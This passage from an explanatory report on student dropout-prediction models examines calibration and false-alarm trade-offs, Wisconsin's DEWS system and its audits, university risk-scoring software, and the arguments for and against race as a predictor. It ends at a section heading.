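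### One cut-off, two groups

Suppose a model scores two groups of 1,000 students, and 10% of group A and 30% of group B will drop out. Every student gets a risk score of either 0.05 or 0.50. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so 5% of the students with a score of 0.05 drop out, as do half of those with a score of 0.50. The school flags everyone with a score of 0.50.

The dropout rates determine how many flags each group gets. If n students in group A have a score of 0.50, then:

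0.50·n + 0.05·(1,000 − n) = 100

This gives n = 50 ÷ 0.45, or about 111. For group B, the total is 300 instead of 100, so n is about 556.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students flagged | 111 | 556 |
| Flagged students who stay | 56 | 278 |
| All students who stay | 900 | 700 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 50% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 6% | 40% |
| Miss rate | 44% | 7% |

An adviser would find the flags equally reliable for both groups. But a student who was going to stay is more than six times as likely to be flagged in group B as in group A.

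The gap follows from the base rates. Let w be the share of flags that are wrong, so that there are w ÷ (1 − w) wrong flags for every right one. The right flags, as a share of the group, are the base rate times (1 − miss rate). Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags, and dividing by the share of students who stay gives:

false alarm rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [w ÷ (1 − w)] × (1 − miss rate)

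The false alarm rate is 0.11 × 1 × 0.56, or 6%, for group A and 0.43 × 1 × 0.93, or 40%, for group B. Chouldechova uses this relation to prove that the error measures cannot all be equal. If half the flags in each group are wrong, the school can lower group B's false alarm rate to 6% only by missing 86% of the group B students who leave.

Any model that produced these scores would have the same gap, whether or not it received the group as an input.

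### How a score became a colour

About 6,000 students drop out of Wisconsin's public schools each year, most of them in the last two years of high school, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's fact sheet *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*. The department wanted to identify likely dropouts in middle school and to narrow some of the country's widest racial gaps in graduation rates. In 2022, 94% of white students graduated on time, compared with 82% of Hispanic students and 71% of Black students, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023).

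The department had first asked for $20 million in grants for struggling districts. Governor Scott Walker instead cut nearly $800 million from state school funding. In 2012, the department began piloting a prediction system. *Of Needles and Haystacks*, a 2015 paper by the system's builder, Jared Knowles, describes how it scored more than 225,000 students using records that schools already had to submit.

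*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the system, based on nearly a decade of the state's data. The model used more than 40 inputs, including the student's race, gender, disability, attendance, state test scores, suspensions, changes of school, and whether family income was low enough for free or reduced-price lunch. Other inputs described the student's year group, such as its average test scores and the share of its members who were not white.

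Each year the department fitted a new model for each grade, using the five most recent classes whose outcomes it knew. Because those outcomes aren't known for years, the department fitted the 2020–21 model for eighth graders to students who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 through 2015–16.

Todd Feathers, who reported The Markup's investigation, told PBS's *Here and Now* that researchers working on early warning systems had found that race improved accuracy. In *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a help page for schools, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction explained it more gently, saying that demographic attributes helped to compare each student with the most similar earlier students. The Markup found that the department's action guide for schools did not mention that race, gender and lunch status were key inputs.

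The score ran from 0 to 100 and estimated a student's chance of graduating within four years of starting high school, so a low score meant high risk. Each score also had a margin of error, which was about 3 points for most students. The department compared the resulting range with a cut-off of 78.5:

- A student with a score of 74 had a range of 71 to 77, entirely below the cut-off, and got a red label for high risk.
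- A student with a score of 77 had a range of 74 to 80, which included the cut-off, and got a yellow label for moderate risk.
- A student with a score of 83 had a range of 80 to 86, entirely above the cut-off, and got a green label for low risk.

A student labelled red could still be likely to graduate, since a score of 74 implied about a three in four chance of graduating on time. The department had chosen the cut-off of 78.5 to get a suitable number of students in each category, and schools could set their own.

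Perdomo and colleagues report how many students got each label and how often they graduated. For a typical 1,000 students, their figures imply roughly this:

| Label | Students | Graduated on time | Did not graduate on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 70% | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 83% | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 97% | 25 |

About half of the students who did not graduate on time had red labels, and about 63% had red or yellow labels. The real shares may be lower. Statewide, closer to 100 students in 1,000 do not graduate on time, and some of those missing from this table may have had too little data to get a score. The system's AUC was 80%, below the 86% Knowles had estimated when building it.

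### What schools did with the labels

Schools received new scores twice a year for students in grades six to nine. The main users were high school counsellors, who used them to decide which incoming ninth graders to look at first. The department recommended starting with students labelled high risk but did not require it.

The department published an action guide and ran training sessions. But Clune and Knowles (2016), in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*, cite an unpublished study of middle school principals which found that the link between the predictions and any help for students was weaker than it could have been. They explain that the department could give schools free data but had no money, rewards or penalties to make them act on it. The state's list also differed from the schools' own lists, and some students appeared on only one of them.

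Estimates of how many districts used the scores vary. Perdomo and colleagues found that about two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year between 2018 and 2021, with heavier use in larger and poorer districts. The Markup informally surveyed districts, and 38% of the 80 that replied said they used the predictions. Logging in once a year is weak evidence of use, and districts with strong views may have been more likely to answer a reporter, so neither figure measures how often a score changed what happened to a student.

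The consequences could differ widely. One superintendent told The Markup that the state had handed over the data and left the district to work out what to do with it. In Racine, middle schools once used the scores to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom.

### Two audits

The department ran its own check of the system's fairness in 2021. According to The Markup's main story on the system, the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students. On this evidence, the system gave too many red labels to Black students who were going to graduate.

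Perdomo and colleagues examined calibration instead, using data on about 215,000 students from four classes of eighth graders. The scores were too low for everyone, but more so for white students. Among students with an 80% graduation rate, white students had scores of about 35 and non-white students about 60. A counsellor who worked up from the lowest score would reach the white students first, although both groups were equally at risk.

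Across the whole range of scores, non-white students graduated less often than white students with the same score. Some white students just inside the high-risk category were therefore more likely to graduate than non-white students just outside it. Perdomo and colleagues found similar patterns for students with disabilities and for students who qualified for free or reduced-price lunch. On this evidence, the system gave too little priority to the students it was meant to help.

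### How both findings can be true

The worked example shows that a group with a higher dropout rate can have far more false alarms even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. The gap can remain when the scores understate that group's risk. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black students graduate at Wisconsin's 2022 rates. The numbers of flags below are invented:

| | White students | Black students |
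|---|---|---|
| Did not graduate on time | 60 | 290 |
| Flagged | 60 | 550 |
| Flagged and did not graduate on time | 15 | 220 |
| Flagged but graduated on time | 45 | 330 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 75% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 4.8% | 46.5% |

The false alarm rate is almost 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, as in the state's analysis. Yet 40% of flagged Black students fail to graduate on time, compared with 25% of flagged white students, so a counsellor who treated all flagged students alike would underestimate the Black students' risk. The same would happen with unflagged students, since about 16% of the Black students and 5% of the white students do not graduate on time.

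The two problems call for opposite changes. Correcting the ranking would raise Black students' estimated risk relative to white students', so more Black students who were going to graduate would get red labels. Reducing false alarms, for example by requiring a higher estimated risk before a Black student gets a red label, would also remove the label from some Black students who were not going to graduate. A school that uses the labels to offer tutoring has more reason to worry about the ranking, while one that uses them as Racine did has more reason to worry about false alarms.

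This reconciliation assumes that the state calculated the false alarm rate as this example does, as a share of the students who graduated. The Markup's wording instead describes the share of flags that are wrong. It reported in its summary that the system was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time, and wrong more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white students.

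A 42-point gap in that measure is hard to reconcile with Perdomo and colleagues' results. They found that white students with scores of about 35 graduated around 80% of the time, and those with higher scores more often. If three-quarters of the flagged white students scored at least 35, at least 60% of flags on white students were wrong, and a share 42 points higher for Black students would exceed 100%. The comparison is imperfect because Perdomo and colleagues grouped all non-white students together and may have covered different years, but the 42-point figure more likely refers to the ordinary false alarm rate.

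The department did not release the separate rates behind the 42-point gap, which would have settled the question. When Feathers filed a public records request, the department supplied counts of each risk label by race and district (*DEWS and CCREWS district data*). The counts include red labels but not whether students went on to graduate, so they cannot be used to calculate either measure.

### Whether race as an input caused the gaps

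Neither audit compared the system with a version that left out race, and no other published study appears to have done so. Blaming the gaps on the use of race is therefore an inference, even when an expert does it. Ryan Baker, whose paper with colleagues argues against demographic predictors, does so in The Markup.

The inference is reasonable. If race had a large weight, it could have pushed Black students with good attendance and test scores below the cut-off. But the worked example shows that a large gap in false alarms can arise without race as a predictor, and the blind course model in Virginia also flagged Black students more often. Removing race might have reduced false alarms in Wisconsin but made the ranking worse. It might also have changed little, because the model would still have used each year group's racial make-up, test scores and poverty rate.

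When The Markup asked whether the system was racist, a department spokesperson replied that the analysis was "math that reflects our systems." This partly answers the charge about false alarms, since unequal graduation rates could explain much of that gap. It doesn't answer Perdomo and colleagues' finding that scores mean different things for different groups, which is an error in the predictions.

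Their study also has indirect evidence about the cause of that error, because a new model that included race did not repeat it. They fitted the model to a random 80% of the eighth graders, using race, the system's other inputs, and some additional census and school finance data. On the remaining students, it was well calibrated overall and for non-white students.

The age of the state's training data is one possible explanation. The new model was trained on data from the same years on which Perdomo and colleagues tested it, while the state had to score current students with a model fitted to much earlier classes. If graduation rates had risen faster for white students with weak records than for similar non-white students, the state's scores would have come to underestimate white students' chances of graduating in particular. Perdomo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

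Wisconsin's system shows that including race as a predictor is not enough to calibrate a model's scores within racial groups, because its model used race and the scores were still off by different amounts for different groups.

### Whether a red label helped anyone graduate

If the system worked as intended, students with a red label would get help that made the predicted outcome less likely. To test this, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Students whose scores differ by a fraction of a point are almost the same in other respects, so if some are labeled red and others yellow, a difference in graduation rates between the two groups is probably due to the label.

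The analysis covered 1,888 students within one point of the line between moderate and high risk, in districts that had logged in to the system. A red label instead of a yellow one raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 11.6). The estimate fell to 2.4 points when the band around the line was twice as wide, and rose to 5.7 when it was half as wide. The estimated effect of a yellow label instead of a green one was 2.2 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.1).

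An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is about as large as the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin high school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or a slight harm. For non-white students the estimate was 1.8 points, with an interval from −7 to 10.7, so the study cannot show whether the labels narrowed or widened the racial gap.

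The Markup's summary went further than this evidence allows when it reported that the system had "no effect" on the graduation rates of students labelled high risk. It drew on findings the researchers had shared before publication. Perdomo and colleagues posted the first version of their study in April 2023, revised it that September, and published it at a conference on algorithmic fairness in 2025. The later versions say the system may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points.

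Other trials suggest that the result depends on what follows the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues cite a randomised trial in 73 Midwestern schools, about half of which adopted an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly fewer chronically absent students but no fewer students with suspensions or low grades. A data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 points in a six-year randomised trial, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. That trial tested the advising as well as the predictions, whereas the Wisconsin study measured the effect of a label, and schools decided how to respond to it.

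### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed a score for each student. They fitted a second model using only facts about a student's year group, school and district, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and local income, so students in the same setting got practically the same score. They tested both models on about 40,000 students and looked at the 11% each rated most at risk, the share the state labelled high risk.

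| | Model with individual data | Model with school and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below average | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The individual model found students at somewhat higher risk, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference would not matter in practice. Suppose the available help raises any struggling student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so helping 11% of them, or about 7,150 students, would produce about 360 more graduates whichever list the state used. Both lists were good enough because they avoided students who would almost certainly graduate anyway.

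The argument depends on help having the same effect on every student on both lists. If help instead prevented 15% of the failures to graduate on time, about 420 more students would graduate on time with the individual list and about 340 more with the school list. Perdomo and colleagues think students on the school list might respond better to help because their attendance and test scores are closer to what graduation requires, but did not measure this.

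Their approach works in Wisconsin because its school districts are highly segregated by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. In those five, over two-thirds of the students are Black or Hispanic, and more than 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. Students at the same school also have similar chances of graduating, so individual data add little to a model that already includes the school. Adding all the individual inputs to the school and district model reduced its squared error by about 10%, and attendance alone accounted for 4%.

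School-level targeting also lets a state offer smaller classes or better buildings, which it could not provide to one student at a time. Its main drawback is that it can miss struggling students in successful districts. In the test, one in ten students had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the individual model but fell outside the school model's high-risk group. Perdomo and colleagues expect these students' schools to have more staff time for them.

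This design removed each student's own race from the model, but the inputs still included the share of the year group that was not white and the share of the district that was Black. A separate model that used the school and district data to predict whether a student was white was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 25% for always guessing the majority. The school model's scores were well calibrated for non-white students partly because the school and district data revealed so much about who the students were.

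Perdomo and colleagues think the results may hold in similar Midwestern states, such as Minnesota and Illinois. They caution against applying them to places with a very different social and geographic make-up, such as New York City, without further study. A college is also a different setting, because all its students attend the same institution. It could compare departments or its students' high schools, but those might predict dropout much less well than Wisconsin's districts did.

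### Withdrawal in 2023

The Markup published its investigation in April 2023, with interviews with students who found the labels stigmatising. The department told PBS Wisconsin that the system used past outcomes to direct support to students who might need it. García Mathewson reported in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that by September the department was studying the system and considering changes. A spokesperson acknowledged that the department had heard concerns for some time.

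On 12 October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction removed the scores from the dashboard that schools used, along with those from a similar system for college and career readiness. In a letter to district administrators, the department called this a pause to explore data tools that would meet staff and students' current needs. It did not mention race, accuracy or either audit in the letter, so it is unclear how much the criticism contributed to the decision. The Markup's *We’re Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), an essay by two Black high school students who had spoken to Feathers, noted the removal two months later.

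The department has not announced a replacement. In August 2026 its website still carried the notice that the department was evaluating the future of the two systems and that districts should rely on local data in the meantime. Schools have simpler tools on the same dashboard. A flyer from the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) lists two of them as early warning tools. One helps schools find students at risk of chronic absence, and the other shows which students may fall into the "target group" that counts separately in a school's state report card. The department released the 2025–26 edition of the target group tool in October 2025.

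Wisconsin's on-time graduation rate reached 92% in 2024–25, the highest since the state adopted its current measure in 2009–10, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal*. Most students in that class were in middle school while the warning system was still running, so the record rate is not evidence that schools did better without it.

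## How scores affect the staff and students who see them

An accurate prediction can still do harm, because staff and students react to it. Baker and colleagues build most of their case against demographic predictors on how people use scores. They argue that staff can't act on a student's race, that a score based on race may reinforce bias, and that demographic categories describe many students poorly.

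### What staff can do with the information

Baker and colleagues define demographic variables as characteristics that a school cannot change for practical or ethical reasons. Some characteristics are hard to classify. A school can't change the language a family speaks at home, but it can teach a student enough English to leave the official category of English learner.

Most warning systems give staff reasons as well as scores. The BrightBytes dashboard, for example, shows a student's absences, grades and disciplinary incidents. A counsellor who sees that a student is often absent can find out why and try to help, but seeing that the student is Black doesn't suggest a next step. Two students from the same disadvantaged group may also need different help if one misses school to look after a relative and the other disrupts lessons.

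Schools run effective programmes for particular groups, and Baker and colleagues support them. But the researchers think schools should look for gaps between groups with statistical models designed for that purpose, and leave group membership out of predictions about individual students.

They also argue that a demographic variable can hide one that staff could act on. Homeless students miss more school, for instance, and may also drop out more for reasons that school records don't capture. Baker and colleagues say that including homelessness makes it harder for a model to assess the role of attendance. For a regression with plenty of data, the opposite is true. Suppose the actual risk of dropping out is:

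risk = 0.10 + 0.20·H + 0.20·A

Half of the students who are often absent are homeless, compared with 10% of the rest. A regression that includes homelessness gives absence its correct weight of 0.20. A regression that omits homelessness gives absence a weight of 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.28. With that weight, the school would expect too much from improving attendance.

The argument works better for methods that choose between correlated inputs. A short decision tree, for example, might split students by homelessness and never use attendance. The argument also works for dashboards that list only the few most important reasons. Baker and colleagues cite real systems in which a single demographic variable accounted for over a quarter of the predictive power. But a college could still show advisers each student's absences, whatever inputs the model uses.

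### Biased records and biased readers

A 2013 paper by Wolff and others reported that an unnamed demographic variable improved predictions of course grades. Baker and colleagues recount that the researchers, when asked at a conference, said the variable was race. Among students with the same assignment grades and participation, those from a historically disadvantaged group got lower course grades.

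Wolff and the other researchers saw this as a better way to find students at risk. Baker and colleagues thought it looked like biased marking. Telling instructors that these students were at higher risk would not fix that, and might convince them that their marks were right. A college would do better to investigate the marking. Exams or other work might also have counted towards the course grade, so the pattern does not prove bias, and the model cannot show which explanation is right.

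An earlier section showed how an aware model can reproduce biased marks. Staff who see its predictions may also come to believe that a student's group causes the predicted outcome. They might then expect less of the group's members and treat them accordingly, which would make the predictions come true.

### Categories that fit badly

A model with one weight for "Black" adjusts every Black student's score in the same direction, although the category covers people with very different histories. In Seattle, nearly 40% of the students recorded as Black or African American speak a language other than English at home. In Britain, "White" includes Roma and Irish Traveller students. Baker and colleagues argue that such variables can improve predictions for typical members of a group while making them worse for other members.

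Adding a demographic category to a model can make predictions worse for groups too small to have their own category. Suppose a school punishes African American and Native American students too harshly for minor offences, but has enough records to include a category only for African American students. Adding that category may reduce the weight on disciplinary incidents, the only input that reflected the Native American students' situation. Predictions for Native American students could then get worse in exchange for a slight improvement in those for African American students.

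First-generation status can be just as uneven. One college may count a student whose parents started a degree without finishing it, and another may not. But a model that omits these categories also treats dissimilar students alike if the rest of their records match, so testing can partly settle whether including a category helps. A college can run that test only for subgroups it records.

### From an input to a different outcome

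An aware model can harm a student through stereotyping only if the attribute changes her score and staff see that score. The score must then lower their expectations of her, and those lower expectations must change how they treat her in a way that hurts her performance.

In Virginia, researchers found that adding race as a predictor lowered Black students' predicted chances of passing a course but barely changed predictions of who would complete a degree. Some dashboards list race as a reason for a student's score. Others show only a colour or a risk level, so staff may not know that race affected the score.

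The classic study of expectations is *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968). Rosenthal and Jacobson randomly chose about a fifth of the children at a Californian elementary school and told teachers that a test had identified these children as about to make rapid progress. Over the school year, the chosen children gained about 12 IQ points on average and the others gained about 8. Almost all the difference came from the first and second grades. Critics such as Robert Thorndike objected that the IQ test was unsuitable for the youngest children, some of whom had implausibly low scores at the start.

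Raudenbush (1984) combined 18 experiments of this kind and found that false information affected children's IQ scores mainly when teachers had known the children for two weeks or less. This matters for warning systems because a counsellor with a list of incoming ninth graders knows little else about them. But in most of these experiments, researchers tried to raise teachers' expectations, whereas a high-risk flag could lower a counsellor's.

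In *Teacher Expectations Matter* (2020), Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang studied teachers' ordinary expectations, using the national survey of 2002 tenth graders that Gándara and colleagues later used. For each student, two teachers said how far they expected the student to go in education. By comparing students whose teachers disagreed, the researchers estimated that 10% higher expectations raise the chance of completing college by about 1.2%. This estimate assumes that the disagreements did not reflect something about the student that also affected her chance of completing college.

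The estimate gives a rough idea of the harm a label could do. Suppose a high-risk label makes a teacher lower a student's expected chance of earning a degree by one fifth, from 60% to 48%. The student's actual chance would fall by about 2.4%, for example from 50% to 48.8%. If switching from a blind to an aware model gave this label to an extra 5% of a group, the group's overall completion rate would fall by 0.06 percentage points. The harm would be greater if several members of staff saw the label over several years.

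Papageorge and colleagues also found that teachers were too optimistic on average, and that white teachers were too optimistic by a wider margin about white students than about Black students. If optimism helps students, a perfectly accurate score could harm them by correcting it. A blind model would carry the same risk.

Labels can also affect students directly. Papay, Murnane and Willett (2016) compared Massachusetts students who scored just above and just below the cut-offs between labels on state tests. Low-income students in cities who received the better label were more likely to go to college than those who had almost the same score but received the worse label.

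### Trials that gave staff risk scores

Plak and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial at a large Dutch university, giving student counsellors predictions of which first-year students were likely to drop out. The predictions identified at-risk students well but did not reduce dropout or increase the credits students earned. The trial did not isolate the effect on counsellors' expectations. In Wisconsin, the estimated effect of a red label was positive but too uncertain to rule out a small harm. Both results combine any benefit from extra help with any harm from stigma.

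There is less evidence about how staff treat flagged students. *Lost in Translation* (2022) reports interviews with researchers who build and study educational prediction tools. One warned that a teacher who saw only a risk score might spend less time on a student who seemed unlikely to graduate. Another thought that telling at-risk students their probability of failure was very unlikely to help them. These are informed opinions rather than measurements of what happens when teachers or students see the scores.

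The usual design of education trials makes such effects hard to find. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that researchers tend to assign students or classes at random even when the tool is meant to influence teachers or counsellors. If the same counsellor advises both flagged students and the comparison group, a change in her beliefs about first-generation students will affect both, so comparing the two groups will not reveal it. Researchers would need to assign counsellors at random instead.

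No published experiment appears to have given staff labels from aware and blind versions of the same model, so the effect of the choice on expectations, treatment and outcomes is unknown. Baker and colleagues suggest recording staff decisions and measuring staff members' racial beliefs before and after they use a system for several months. A useful trial would also vary whether staff know that race is an input, because that knowledge could matter even if using race changed nobody's label.

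A blind model does not prevent stereotyping either. Virginia's blind course model flagged a larger share of Black students than of white students, and an adviser working through such a list could notice the pattern. An aware model adds to the problem by changing some students' labels and what staff believe about why students are flagged.

### Advisers, risk scores and easier majors

In 2021 Feathers reported for The Markup that more than 500 American universities used risk algorithms in Navigate, advising software from EAB. EAB trained each university's models on two to more than ten years of that university's own records. Universities had a financial reason to keep students enrolled. Forty-one states spent less per student on public higher education in 2018 than in 2008, by an average of 13%.

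Feathers obtained risk data from four large public universities: Massachusetts Amherst, Wisconsin–Milwaukee, Houston and Texas A&M. The software labelled Black students high risk at up to four times the rate of white students, according to The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021). At several universities, race was a "high impact predictor", one of the inputs that most influenced the score.

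These figures compare how often students received the label. They don't show how often the label was wrong or how much of the gap came from including race.

The main concern was how advisers used the scores. Each score estimated a student's risk of dropping out if she stayed in her chosen major, and a feature called Major Explorer showed how the risk might change if she switched. Faculty members told Feathers that the software encouraged them to steer high-risk students towards "easier" majors and away from maths and science. Ruha Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton, said that advisers already discouraged Black, Latino and Indigenous students from certain majors, and "now these gatekeepers are armed with 'complex' math."

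Including race in a model can make switching majors look more attractive. Suppose a model without race gives a Black student a 30% risk of dropping out in engineering and 15% in business. A model with race might add 0.4 to her log-odds of dropping out, which would raise those risks to 39% and 21%. The apparent benefit of switching would rise from 15 points to 18, although her academic record is the same. Either model could mislead her, because business students differ from engineering students in many ways, and their results don't show how she would do if she switched.

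EAB's Ed Venit told Feathers that universities chose which variables to use, and that the option to include race was meant to highlight disparities and prompt universities to act on them. This only works if staff know what is in the score. Yet advisers and faculty rarely received any explanation or training, according to The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021). At several universities, including Texas A&M, even administrators did not know the models used race.

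After the investigation, Texas A&M said it would remove the scores from advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for models without race. Houston made no changes. At Massachusetts Amherst, one professor said the university seemed to have hidden the scores from some users, but another professor could still see them. Iris Palmer, an adviser at the think tank New America, doubted that removing race would solve the problem, because other inputs could stand in for it. She thought the software could be useful if it clearly explained each score and universities trained their staff.

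The claim that scores steer students into different majors is based on the software's design and faculty accounts, since The Markup did not measure how many students changed majors because of a score. A university could address this risk by removing the comparison between majors, whether or not its model used race.

### What Wisconsin's students said

Students in Wisconsin did not know that the state's warning system had given them scores until reporters told them. Christopher Lyons, a Black student who graduated from a Kenosha high school in 2022, told The Markup that the system made students of colour feel separated, as if they "automatically have less". Kennise Perry, who had attended schools in Milwaukee and then in a mostly white suburb, thought her schools had probably considered her high risk. She believed that the people around a student make the difference between those who succeed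 and those who don't.

Mia Townsend, who attended Cudahy High School near Milwaukee, was shocked that the state used race to predict students' futures, and wanted it to use the information to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas. Her schoolmate Maurice Newton, who was working three jobs while taking college-level courses and leading the school's Black Student Union, thought it was wrong to predict students' futures at all. He said the words "high risk" would discourage students who were already struggling. Removing race from the model would address only part of Townsend's objection and little of Newton's.

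Townsend also describes a counsellor who cited her uneven grades and would not recommend her for Advanced Placement classes, which are college-level courses taught in high school. Newton and her parents encouraged her to apply anyway, and she later enjoyed classes in literature and psychology. Nothing links the counsellor's advice to the warning system. But a blind model would also use grades, so information that seems neutral and actionable can still lead staff to expect too little.

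These accounts suggest that some students mind being scored this way even if the school only intends to help, but they don't show whether labels changed anyone's results. *Beyond "Fairness"* (Madaio, Blodgett and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between harm from how a system distributes resources and harm from how it represents people. Comparing error rates can reveal the first kind but may miss the second. Madaio and colleagues also think researchers too rarely ask whether students want the prediction.

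### The charge of colour-blindness

Leaving race out can mislead staff too. Suppose two students misbehave the same way, but the school suspends the Black student and only warns the white student. A model without race gives the Black student a higher risk score, and the dashboard lists the suspension as the reason. The principal may conclude that students who misbehave drop out, and never ask why the school suspends more Black students.

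Critics call it colour-blind racism to treat two students' records as if the students had faced the same conditions. Yu and colleagues apply this criticism to dropout models, arguing that a model should capture the inequalities that expose some groups to greater hardship.

Baker and colleagues take this objection seriously. They compare it with the work of the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who describes four ways in which people excuse racial inequality without claiming that any race is inferior:

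- Abstract liberalism appeals to equal opportunity while ignoring how unequal people's opportunities are.
- Minimisation holds that racism no longer has much effect on people's lives.
- Naturalisation treats racial patterns as natural.
- Cultural racism blames a group's supposed values.

Baker and colleagues agree that a blind model can encourage the first two. But they think an aware model can encourage cultural racism, since a teacher who sees race listed as a reason for a student's score may decide that the student's family doesn't value education. Both sides are predicting how staff will misread a dashboard, and nobody has measured which misreading is more common.

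In the suspension example, a model that includes race could also correct the risk score. If behaviour predicts dropping out and the school suspends Black students for milder behaviour, a suspension is weaker evidence of risk for a Black student. A model that can weight suspensions differently for each group would lower the Black student's score. The dashboard might still list the suspension as the main reason for the score, so a better score would not necessarily reveal the discrimination.

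Baker and colleagues also reply that excluding race as a predictor does not mean ignoring it, because they want colleges to check their models with demographic data. This reply holds only if a college acts on what it finds. If a college found the same shortfall as in Virginia's blind course model and changed nothing, it would knowingly offer help to some white students ahead of Black students who were more likely to fail.

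Another argument for including demographics is that a system should meet every group's needs. Yu and colleagues attribute this argument to a review by Paquette, Li and colleagues (2020), *Who's Learning?*. *Who's Learning?* warns that treating groups identically can affect them differently, and that an accurate algorithm can still be unfair. But it also cautions that demographic categories often stand in for biological, cultural and environmental conditions, and that information about behaviour may be a better basis for personalised teaching. For example, asking students whether they know how to apply for financial aid would identify those who need help with the application more reliably than first-generation status would.

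### When the setting changes the answer

Baker and colleagues do not reject demographic predictors in every case. They consider them less risky when the person affected makes the final choice or when little is at stake. For example, software that recommends colleges could use a student's first-generation status to suggest a college that is unusually good at helping first-generation students graduate. The student would still decide where to apply.

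Even then, small differences can grow. If software shows girls slightly fewer engineering courses because girls in earlier years chose them less often, fewer girls will choose them, and the next version will be trained on those choices. Baker and colleagues also note that some colleges had asked a recommendation service not to advertise them to certain underrepresented groups.

They see more danger when someone else uses the prediction to decide what happens to a student. A master's programme that admitted only applicants whom an aware model expected to succeed could exclude a group whose lower success rate came from past disadvantage. If a school predicted violence, students from a group with more reported incidents could face closer surveillance. If it offered after-school activities to those at risk, it could overlook students from other groups. Optional tutoring falls in between, because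 staff decide who gets the offer and the student decides whether to accept it.

The same reasoning affects which other inputs a college should keep. Baker and colleagues distinguish proxies from mediators, which are inputs that the attribute affects and that in turn affect the outcome. Their example of a pure proxy is a food parcel that the government gives to every poor family and nobody else. Receiving one would predict dropout exactly as well as poverty does, so removing poverty from the model but keeping the parcel would change nothing. Absence is a mediator if poverty makes students miss school and this makes them more likely to drop out. Baker and colleagues would consider keeping mediators because staff can act on them.

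They conclude that colleges should use demographic data to check models, and may also use it as a constraint when fitting them, but should rarely use it as a predictor. Anyone who uses it as a predictor should explain why the usual risks don't apply and look for harmful effects. They compare this to skipping a test on held-back data, which is occasionally justified but needs a good reason. They give stronger evidence for how these harms could happen than for how often they happen.

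### What people outside the field would leave out

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people without AI training to write rules for judging a credit-rating model. Half said the model should not use certain features at all. Eight were willing to let it use certain features if those features had little or no influence on the result.

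Many of the features they objected to had no special legal protection. One participant wanted to exclude gender, foreign worker status and information about the applicant's telephone. Another thought decisions should depend on savings and salary but understood why a bank might consider age. A third would let the model have information about gender as long as applicants who differed only in gender got the same prediction. In a simple regression, that means giving gender a weight of zero, which produces a blind model.

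The sample is too small to show how common these views are, and the researchers had explained which features the law protects before participants wrote their rules. Credit rating also differs from advising, because a high-risk score can lead to a refusal of credit, while in advising it can lead to an offer of help. Students might object less to a feature that helped them get tutoring.

The participants wrote 47 rules in all, and eight people wrote rules about both the model's inputs and its results. These two kinds of rules can conflict. For example, someone may want a model to ignore gender and also to make mistakes equally often for men and women, but a model that ignores gender may make mistakes more often for one group than the other.

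## Designs that use the attribute without making it an ordinary predictor

A college can use group membership to check or correct a model without giving membership its own weight in every student's score. The six designs in this table need group labels at different stages, and only some work with a model that a college has bought and can't refit.

| Design | When the college needs group labels | Works with a bought model |
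|---|---|---|
| Audit of a blind model | When checking past predictions | Yes |
| Average value for everyone | When fitting the model | No |
| Fairness constraint | When fitting the model | No |
| Different cut-offs by group | When setting the cut-offs and when flagging students | Yes |
| Calibration in subgroups | When working out the corrections and when scoring students | Yes |
| Better data | When finding out whom the model predicts badly | Only if the vendor accepts new inputs |

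### Auditing a blind model

An analyst scores a past class with the blind model and only then adds the group labels. For each group, she compares predicted risk with the share of students who left, and calculates the false alarm and miss rates. In the earlier postcode example, she would find that the model understates first-generation students' risk by an average of 4.1 points and overstates everyone else's by 3.4.

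Baker and colleagues favour this design, but an audit alone does not change anyone's score. Wisconsin's education department found a 42-point gap in false alarms in 2021 but kept sending scores to schools until October 2023.

Auditing many models and choosing the fairest may still leave a college with an unfair one. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Machine learning for public policy*, built a large set of models for a Kansas county that wanted to offer mental health support to people at risk of going to jail. Every model had a significant gap in miss rates between white and non-white people until the researchers adjusted the model.

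### Giving everyone the average value

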